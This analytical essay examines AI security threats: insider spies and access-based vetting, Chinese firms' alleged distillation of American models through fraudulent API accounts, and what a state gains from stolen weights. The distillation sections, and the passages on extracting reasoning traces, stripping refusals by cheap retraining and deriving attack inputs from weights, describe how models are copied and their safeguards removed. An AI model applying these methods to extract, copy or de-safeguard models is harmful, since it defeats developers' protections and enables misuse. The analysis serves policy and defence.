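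Triolo's objection also has merit. Nobody outside the companies and the intelligence agencies can test the claim, which casts suspicion on every Chinese colleague. Coxon's research job let him see how the companies hire, but not necessarily any counter-intelligence work. An intelligence analyst who had only Coxon's published reasons might call the event likely, but would have to state low confidence in that judgment.

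### The case for excluding foreign nationals

Coxon favours mandatory background checks and possibly hiring limits like those in aerospace. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, has also warned about foreign nationals at AI companies. According to Mint, she told Fox News Digital that a spy could do harm just by learning what a company is working on and with whom, without stealing a whole model. Senators Banks and Grassley had raised the same worry in their letters to AI companies in the spring.

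The argument for exclusion starts from the premise that foreign states want people inside AI developers, which is hard to dispute given the value of what the developers hold.

It then assumes that a state has more power over its own nationals than over other people. This assumption is reasonable for China. A 2017 law obliges Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work, many Chinese researchers abroad have family at home, and state talent programmes reward those who bring their knowledge back. But this power depends on relatives, property and career plans more than on citizenship. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese national who grew up in Canada and has no close family in China.

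The argument also holds only if nationality predicts who is dangerous well enough to justify acting on it. The example of 5,000 employees implies an average of 2.3 spies. Even if all of them came from a group of 1,000 Chinese employees, dismissing the whole group would remove more than 430 innocent people for each spy. Someone who thinks a stolen model could lead to millions of deaths might accept that, but they would still have to show that dismissal works better than less drastic measures, such as closer monitoring of the few people who can copy the weights.

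Excluding staff by nationality works only if the foreign intelligence service can't easily recruit someone else. A ban on Saudi nationals would have missed Abouammo, who was born in Egypt and was living in the United States when a Saudi official bribed him. A ban on Chinese nationals would not have covered Alfozan. Ding and Alfozan were both permanent residents, whom American rules on deemed exports (the release of controlled technology to foreigners inside the country) treat much like citizens. A policy that excluded both men would have to cover permanent residents from many countries.

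Finally, the security gained has to be worth more than the talent lost. According to MacroPolo, an American think tank, researchers from China made up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working in the United States in 2022, and Americans made up 37 per cent. In 2019 the shares were 27 and 31 per cent. MacroPolo drew its sample from papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and judged origin by where each person took their first degree. Some of those it counted as Chinese will have become American citizens, and many worked at universities. Antena 3's statement that almost 40 per cent of employees at American AI laboratories are Chinese therefore goes beyond the data. Still, developers would probably lose a large share of their best researchers under a general ban on Chinese researchers.

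Many of those researchers would be welcome in China. Beijing also worries about what its AI specialists might reveal abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. An American ban could send experienced people to a country that might not let them leave again, and they would take with them what they remember of their former employers' methods. Some would have gone home anyway, but a ban would also force out those who wanted to stay.

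The case for exclusion is strongest for a few posts, such as those with the authority to approve a copy of the weights. There are many more candidates than posts, and one bad appointment could be disastrous. The case is weak for research staff as a whole, because developers would lose a lot of talent and foreign intelligence services have other ways to recruit.

### What the law allows

An American developer could not simply adopt such a ban. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and a company that rejected Chinese applicants but hired other foreigners, such as Indians or Germans, would risk a lawsuit. The Immigration and Nationality Act also protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents from discrimination by citizenship status. It gives temporary visa holders much less protection, so a company has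 more freedom to refuse all visa sponsorship than to reject applicants of one nationality.

Both statutes make exceptions, mainly where the government has imposed a security requirement. That explains much of the difference between how an AI company and a defence contractor can vet staff, although contractors can be sued too. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, accusing it of wrongly citing export rules to turn away refugees and people granted asylum. The department dropped the case in 2025.

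The law also limits what a private employer can learn about an applicant. Federal law restricts medical questions before a job offer and bars most private companies from screening applicants with lie detectors, which American intelligence agencies use routinely. In California, where several leading developers are based, most employers must make a conditional offer before asking about a criminal record, and may not demand access to a candidate's private social media. Companies cannot search intelligence files, so they may not find out that an applicant's former business partner is a known foreign agent. Lying to a private employer usually puts only the job at risk, whereas lying on a government clearance form is a federal crime.

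### Screening by access

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to help developers withstand attacks by the most capable states, proposes scrutinising staff according to what they can access. It gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for those who look after the model weights, and calls for a review of the level each year or when the job changes.

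Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire for US government security clearances, and the company checks it against sources it can lawfully use. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees at higher levels also accept more extensive duties.

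| Level | What the access agreement covers |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds notice of travel and acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Adds special rules for custodians of the weights and restrictions after leaving the company |

Ding's case suggests that a duty to report foreign contacts will not stop a dishonest employee from hiding them. His contract with Google already forbade conflicting outside work, and he kept quiet about his. The duty is still useful because it makes concealment a clear breach, so a company that discovers an undeclared contact can act before it has proved a theft. But the company has to look for such contacts itself, for instance by checking company registers and investor events for the names of staff in its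 most sensitive roles.

Two-person rules don't depend on honest disclosure. The draft requires two authorised people, at least one of them at SenL-5, to approve operations on the weights, and the company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither can act alone. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the areas where the most sensitive systems run. A foreign service would then have to recruit both, or recruit one and deceive the other.

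Deceiving a colleague may not be very hard. Someone scanned Ding's badge for him because he asked, and a busy engineer may approve a trusted teammate's request without reading it. A two-person rule works better if the second person belongs to another team and has the time and authority to refuse. The rule also protects model weights much better than insights, because a company can require two people to approve copying a file of several terabytes but can't require this every time a researcher reads or remembers a design document.

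Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be enough against the most capable states, and suggest that developers may need the government's help with it. Meanwhile, a company can reduce the number of people whose loyalty it has to judge. If thirty employees can access the weights instead of three hundred, the company can get to know those thirty well, whatever their nationality.

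## Copying a model through its public interface

A customer without access to a model's weights can still learn a lot from its answers. In 2026, American companies and agencies accused six Chinese developers of training their own models on such answers without permission. Anthropic alone had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges by September. China's government denies the accusation and defends the practice.

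### How distillation works

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers of another model, called the teacher. The student's developer starts with its own base model, which can already write fluent text, and chooses a skill to improve, such as repairing software. The developer writes thousands or millions of prompts that exercise the skill, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. It then filters out bad answers, for instance by running the code to see if it works, and trains the student to give the remaining answers when it sees the same prompts.

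This training works much like pre-training. The student takes a prompt and the start of the teacher's answer as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If *p* is 10 per cent, the penalty is about 2.3, and at 50 per cent it is about 0.7. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty, so its answers gradually become more like the teacher's. A company distilling its own model can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to the other possible tokens, which provide more information per answer. An outside customer usually sees only the finished text, so it needs more text to train the student.

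A teacher model can also invent tasks for the student model to practise on, or grade the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, grade answers against a rubric. The grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

The most valuable output for copying a model is often its reasoning trace, the intermediate working that many recent models write before they answer. A model trained on these traces learns more than one trained only on final answers, so developers often hide the traces or show customers only a summary.

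### When it becomes a complaint

Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method but objects to how the Chinese companies obtained Claude's outputs. The big American developers' terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. Anyone who does so anyway needs false accounts, because the developer would close an account opened honestly. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Beijing laboratory breaks its rules just by using Claude.

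Copiers get much of their access from resellers, who run large pools of accounts and replace those that the developer bans. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

It is unclear whether any of this is a crime. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, acknowledges that whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets is a novel question. It is hard to call outputs secret when the company sells them to the public. Prosecutors might have a stronger case under the law against unauthorised computer access, since the copiers used false credentials, but they would struggle to bring anyone in China to court.

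### What the copier gets

Copying a model through its public interface yields only a collection of answers, whereas stealing the weights yields the whole model, including abilities the thief has not thought to test. The copier still needs a base model, chips and engineers to make use of the answers. Training on them improves the copier's model mainly in the areas the prompts covered. When the original is updated, the copier has to collect new answers to keep up. Anthropic saw this when it released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, a Chinese developer, which redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

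A developer can cut off someone who is copying its model through the public interface, which it can't do after its weights are stolen. But the measures that protect weights are of little use against this kind of copying. If each of 16 million exchanges held 2,000 tokens at four bytes each, they would total about 130 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of a frontier model's weights, and the data would leave over months through thousands of accounts. A limit on outgoing data tight enough to stop this would also stop the developer from serving its customers. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights wouldn't help either, because the weights aren't copied.

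Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Whether they do depends largely on the copier. A model trained on the original's refusals would learn to refuse too, but a copier who wants only useful answers will remove the refusals from the training data, and may or may not add safeguards of its own.

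### The accusations

Suspicion of such copying predates the 2026 reports. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

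In February 2026 three American developers also made accusations. OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically and used third-party services to get around its restrictions. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, Lawfare reported. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

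DeepSeek's campaign was small. In some of its prompts, the company asked Claude for censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. It had compared network addresses and details attached to the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This is the right sort of evidence, but Anthropic published only a description of it, so outsiders cannot check it as they can check the malware signatures Google released for UNC6508. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter controls on selling them chips.

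In April, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He argued that the campaigns let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also said distillation can strip out guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the government planned to tell companies about attempts it knew of and help them coordinate. According to TechRadar, the State Department also sent a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asked American diplomats to raise the matter with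 other governments.

The reported numbers then grew quickly. Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 false accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July a White House official accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model with banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. In September, Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges to "suspected" campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu, another Beijing developer) and others, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in the Business Times. Some of the growth may come from better detection, and a count of suspect exchanges will include some innocent ones.

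*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) is the fullest official account. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published it on 8 September. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

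### The Chinese replies

PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the April accusation "pure slander". After American officials called for an investigation in July, China's Commerce Ministry said the claims had no factual or legal basis and accused Washington of AI hegemony, according to Cumhuriyet's *Çin'den ABD'ye yapay zeka şirketlerine yaptırım tehdidini durdurma çağrısı*, which cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

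China's commerce ministry gave its fullest answer on 9 September, the day after the advisory. The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* summarises and translates it. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models extensively. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but offered talks between the governments. In the longer text in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry also complained that some American developers abuse their market power by writing overly broad geographic restrictions into their user agreements.

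The charge of a double standard is weaker than it looks, largely because the companies' terms differ. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid training on their models' outputs, but DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that expressly allows it, so an American company that trains on R1's outputs breaks no terms. The ministry can reasonably object that the American terms are unfair, but that objection is about what the rules should be and doesn't address the allegation of false accounts.

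A stronger charge of hypocrisy concerns training data. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations who say the companies trained on their work illegally. A company that defends training on other people's writing without permission is badly placed to call training on its own model's writing theft, though it can still object to fraud.

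The companies have said little. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's performance came from original changes to its architecture. None of the six firms answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

### Dates that don't fit

The agencies provided details, some of which readers can check against public release dates, though Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objects that they provided no evidence.

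The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and its general-purpose model, V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. The agencies may be referring to later versions of both models.

| DeepSeek version | Released | Listed American models available by then |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
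| R1 | January 2025 | The same |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Adds Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Adds Gemini 2.5 previews and, by six days, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Adds Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Adds Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

(The agencies also list "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names that OpenAI never used. They probably mean small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.)

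If "V3" covers everything up to V3.2, all twelve models could have contributed to it. R1 is harder to explain, because DeepSeek last updated it in May 2025, before GPT-5 came out, and then moved its reasoning abilities into V3.1. The stated period of mid-2025 is wrong whichever DeepSeek versions the agencies meant, since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may have written "mid-2025" when they meant late 2025, or they may have attached a list of every model seen in DeepSeek's traffic to a description of an earlier campaign.

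The dates matter most for the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the original V3 report of December 2024, when only two or three of the listed models were available. DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Buying the data would have added little. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens cost $150,000. DeepSeek would have avoided the much larger cost of developing a teacher model, but nobody has published an estimate of the saving.

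The Moonshot list also has problems. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Anyone may download it and train on its outputs without opening an account, so its use is not evidence of wrongdoing. The list also gives "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" as two models, although the second is a nickname for the first. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A later update of M2 could again explain this.

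The agencies' claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train K3 is more plausible, although Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, the month after Anthropic introduced Fable 5. A few weeks would be too short to affect pre-training but could be enough for a late round of post-training, especially if Moonshot can switch teacher models as quickly as MiniMax did.

The people who compiled the lists made these mistakes through carelessness. The mistakes do not clear the companies, since Anthropic had described campaigns by three of the six in February with a different kind of detail. But they make the advisory an unreliable source for which model was used to train which. The advisory's agreement with Anthropic's report also may not be independent confirmation, because the agencies may have relied on the companies' own records.

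### Awareness and direction

The agencies say that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but not that it ordered, paid for or helped with them. If they use "likely" in the official sense, they allow a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the government did not know. CyberScoop goes further, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing.

That caution looks odd by September 2026, because the embassy had been answering these accusations since April, so Chinese officials knew of at least the allegations. The claim is interesting only if they knew before the accusations became public, or knew details that the public did not, and the agencies don't say which they mean.

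The distinction also affects what a government can fairly do in response. If Beijing directed the campaigns, they would be state operations carried out through companies, but if it only tolerated them, they are closer to commercial misconduct that it has no interest in stopping. The published evidence supports the second description. Since a better model attracts more customers, the companies had an obvious commercial motive even without state instructions.

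### How much capability it transfers

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development. The campaigns show how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3, but they could matter a great deal in post-training, which uses much less data.

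Experiments show that training a model on another model's answers has widely varying effects. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters thought the results about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed that the models had mostly picked up its style. They improved a good deal on tasks the training data covered well, but little on tasks it hardly covered.

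DeepSeek found a much larger effect with reasoning. In its 2025 paper on R1, it trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from R1. The Qwen model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no examples from R1, the model solved only 47 per cent. A smaller model can therefore score nearly as well in a narrow field as the model it copies, and at lower cost than through reinforcement learning alone.

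Anthropic's counts for Moonshot and MiniMax are well above 800,000, so a shortage of examples would not have held them back. But DeepSeek owned its teacher model and had the complete reasoning traces. Someone copying a model through an American API usually lacks those traces, which explains the effort to get them. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already completed, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. OpenAI has also disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

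In October 2026 researchers at Xint found another way reasoning traces could leak. The flaw was in OpenAI's compaction, the process that condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the flaw let the researchers move traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Their demonstration is not evidence that a Chinese company had used the flaw.

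There is also some indirect evidence of distillation's value from when the companies tightened their defences. An unnamed person told Reuters in November that safeguards against distillation had partly delayed Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Another said that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead. If the sources are right, distillation was useful enough that losing it set both developers back. But American restrictions on computing power took effect the same month and could delay Z.AI and Moonshot further, so the two effects will be hard to separate. Z.AI also released a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4, that week, so the safeguards had not stopped its work.

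Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that measures against distillation would affect the post-training of intermediate releases in the nearer term, while limits on computing power would matter more for the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. This fits the experiments, since distillation can quickly improve a capable base model but someone still has to train that model. Calling distillation the core of Chinese development therefore overstates the evidence, and Moonshot's claim that architecture explains K3 may be true even if Claude also contributed.

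Better evidence would require training the same base model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without, and measuring the difference. Only the developers can do this, but outsiders could look for a rougher sign. If American defences keep improving, and Chinese models fall behind most in the skills that the campaigns targeted, such as coding and using software tools, that would suggest that the teacher's answers had contributed a lot.

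### What the defences cost honest users

The agencies recommend that American companies detect the campaigns, alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with one another.

Detection depends on patterns across many accounts, because each account's use can look ordinary. Anthropic's February figures work out at about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Many honest customers also fit these descriptions. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them belonging to copiers, and a detector that catches 95 per cent of copiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 24,000 copiers and 100,000 honest customers. The company can reduce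 the harm by checking other evidence before it acts, but identity checks are also a burden on customers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, because copiers exploited those most often.

Altering answers is the most troubling of the three measures. The developer subtly changes the model's responses so that the copier unknowingly trains on worse data. This may waste months of the copier's work, whereas a banned copier knows to open another account. But The Next Web points out that every honest customer wrongly suspected would also get worse answers, with no way of knowing. A customer whose account is closed knows to complain, but a programmer or doctor who unknowingly receives a flawed answer might act on it.

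Researchers are especially likely to look like copiers. To measure a model's ability, they send it thousands of similar prompts on one narrow subject, often from a new account and as fast as the service allows. If the company secretly alters the answers, the researchers will publish a wrong result. The agencies suggest that companies inform legitimate researchers, but a company can inform only those it knows about, and it is unlikely to know about a graduate student abroad. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. If it succeeds, it would avoid much of this problem, at least for ordinary users.

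Sharing intelligence helps because a copier can split a campaign among several providers so that none of them sees much of it. Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models shows how one company's defences may send a copier elsewhere. But if developers and cloud providers all act on the same list, a customer whom one of them wrongly suspects could lose access to every leading model. A shared list therefore needs an appeals process and limits on how much of a customer's activity the companies pass on.

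### Sanctions

Just Security argues that private defences cannot solve the problem because copiers who are caught lose only their accounts. It proposes escalating in stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. If they continued, the president would declare a national emergency over the copying of American models, cut off their access to American cloud computing and penalise the people and resellers involved. The last stage would freeze the companies' assets and bar Americans from dealing with them. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, has urged Congress to go further and make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of a company's terms.

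Z.AI's record gives some reason to doubt the first stage. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. The agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The listing made it harder for Z.AI to buy American chips but did not stop it from getting the model's answers through resellers. Penalties on the resellers would target this access more directly, although new resellers could replace them, just as new accounts replace old ones.

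Just Security warns that China could retaliate against harsher sanctions by restricting exports of rare earths, metals for which the United States has few alternative suppliers, and that the sanctions would also hurt foreign businesses that have built products on Chinese models.

In October 2026, the State Department used a 2023 law against trade secret theft to sanction Linwei Ding's start-up and a Chinese investment firm accused of funding it, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The sanctions were based on documents that a jury had found to be trade secrets. To use the same law against distillation, the government would have to show that a model's answer sold to a customer can be a trade secret.

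## What a state would gain by theft or sabotage

How much to spend on preventing theft depends on what a thief would gain. Ro Khanna's warning that China could wipe out the American lead with one click relies on the same argument as most of the debate. The argument is that a leading model gives its owner a military, intelligence or research advantage. A state that steals the weights can run the model on its own chips and remove the safeguards, so, on this view, the theft erases the lead.

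In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that AI systems could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that American spending on data centres would count for little if China could steal the results. At the time, he considered algorithmic secrets more urgent to protect than weights, because companies were still working out the methods that later systems would depend on. He thought weights would become decisive once a model could automate AI research, since a thief could set many copies to work on building the next model.

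### What a leading model is good for

The advantage is easiest to see in hacking. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and has long warned about AI risks, calls Anthropic's Claude Mythos the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects China to have an equally good one within months. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers break in and helps defenders repair the flaws first, so both sides want a head start. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

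Other uses depend less on having the newest model. An agency can probably sort intercepted messages nearly as well with a model that is six months older, and a better aircraft design still needs testing and factories.

A stolen copy would also help a state attack the model. Someone who has the weights can calculate which inputs will make the model misbehave, whereas an outsider has to guess. The state could then use those inputs against any company or agency still running the model. This would be valuable even to a state with a better model of its own.

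### Running the copy

Running a stolen model takes few chips. Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China can buy under American licences, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte weights file would need 15 of them. A working service needs more memory, perhaps 24 chips in three servers. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 to train a model on about 300 rented servers. If each server had the usual eight chips, those machines could hold 100 copies of the stolen model, and each copy could handle many requests at once. An intelligence service would have enough chips to run the model for its hackers and analysts.

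A thief would find it much harder to match what the owner can do with the model. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and produces about 50 times as much, according to 80,000 Hours. Much of what China has comes from abroad. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that by the end of 2027 rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict these rentals. Putting stolen weights in a rented data centre is also risky, because its owner might notice them or let American investigators in.

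A shortage of computing power therefore does little to hinder a thief who wants the model for espionage, but it would hinder one who wants to serve hundreds of millions of customers or run as many automated researchers as the original owner.

### Removing the safeguards

The filters on requests and answers run on the developer's servers, so a stolen copy of the model would not have them. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained Meta's Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, for less than $200 on a single chip. It then refused only about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in their tests.

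A developer can make a stolen model harder to misuse by keeping dangerous material out of its training data, because removing the model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never had. But a model good at programming will have much of what it needs for hacking, and no developer could filter that out and still sell the model to programmers.

This part of the argument is the best supported. It matters most if the weights spread beyond the state that stole them, because a state with its own weapons laboratories needs a model's advice less than a terrorist group does.

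### How far behind China is

The best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months. The gap may be wider than the test scores suggest, because distilled models can do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work. Developers on both sides may also have better unreleased models.

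On computing power alone, researchers expect China to be about 13 months behind. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation, and cites an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation closes roughly half the gap, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. A sixteenfold difference in computing power is four doublings, so a 13-month lag is 3.25 months per doubling. Four times as many chips would be two doublings, or 6.5 months, which is half the lag. Because the figures match so closely, they may come from one calculation, in which case they don't confirm each other.

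The calculation also leaves little room for explanations other than distillation. Chinese engineers can read published research and have made their own improvements, as 80,000 Hours says of DeepSeek. Distillation would explain less of the 6.5 months if some of that time came from these sources.

### What one theft buys

Suppose a rival is six months behind, steals the leader's best model and starts running it immediately. The rival is level with the leader until the leader finishes a better model four months later. For the next two months the rival is behind again, but the stolen model is still better than anything it could have built. After six months its own engineers would have reached that level anyway, and the rival is six months behind again.

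The theft has narrowed the lead for half a year but has not ended it. If the thief needs two months to get the model working on its own chips, it is level for only two months. But hackers who use the model in that time to get into a telephone network could stay there for years after the model is obsolete.

Stolen weights can also help a rival build its next model, because its engineers can train on the complete reasoning traces and token probabilities that customers don't get. The rival gains less from this if it has already distilled a lot through the public interface.

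Stolen insights stay useful longer than stolen weights because they also improve later models. An insight that halves the computing power needed to train a model has the same effect as doubling the rival's computing power, so it would cut the rival's lag by about 3.25 months. The advantage lasts until the rival would have found the method itself or someone publishes it, which could take years. A short description of a training method may therefore be more valuable in the long run than a model's weights.

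All this assumes a single theft. A state that keeps its access to the developer's network can steal each new model as it appears and never fall far behind.

### If the model speeds up AI research

What a state gains from theft changes if the stolen model can do AI research. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that AI progress before 2030 would slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They said it could accelerate if, for instance, AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

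Suppose the model doubles the speed of research for anyone who has it. The leader does two months of ordinary research every month. The rival starts six months behind and works at the old speed until it steals the model or builds an equally good one. The table measures progress in months of ordinary research, starting from the leader's position on the day of the theft.

| Months after the theft | Leader | Rival without the stolen model | Rival with it |
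|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 24 | 12 | 18 |

The theft reduces the rival's eventual lag from 12 months of work to six. The leader covers 12 months of work in six calendar months, so the lag in calendar time falls from six months to three. The rival still benefits from the theft after the leader builds a better model.

Computing power matters much more in this case, because automated researchers need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. If the rival's chips allow it a speed-up of only 25 per cent, stealing the model six months early would gain it one and a half months of work, but it would still keep falling further behind the leader. If the next model triples the speed of research, the leader would pull away even faster unless the rival stole that model too.

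Khanna's "one click" is therefore an exaggeration for a model that people only use, but it is closer to the truth for a model that does most of the work of building its successors, if the thief has enough chips.

### Arguments about the race

Sacks concluded that "every month counts". He argued that if the United States paused for six months and China did not, the United States would lose its lead, and an authoritarian government might build the most powerful systems first. Others reply that racing ahead only produces more to steal, because a developer that releases better models without securing them also funds its rival's progress.

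Chinese developers progress partly by copying American models. If the Americans paused and released no newer ones, Chinese developers would have to close the remaining gap through their own research, with far fewer chips. They could still catch up, but it would probably take them longer than six months. People who argue against slowing down assume instead that China would keep up its present pace during a pause.

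The reply is also weak, because if nearly everything leaked, Chinese companies would be level with American ones by now. They are still six months behind, which suggests that they get only part of what American developers know, although a secret military project could be doing better. Someone who fears China's government more than the technology may think the lead worth having even if the knowledge behind it slowly leaks.

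80,000 Hours, which favours making systems safe even if that slows development, wants the United States to close the routes by which China gets American computing power and models. It points out that some of the people who warned most loudly about the race also pushed to sell more chips abroad, including Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who said China was "nanoseconds behind". This is a good reason to doubt their motives, but it isn't evidence of how fast China would move during an American pause.

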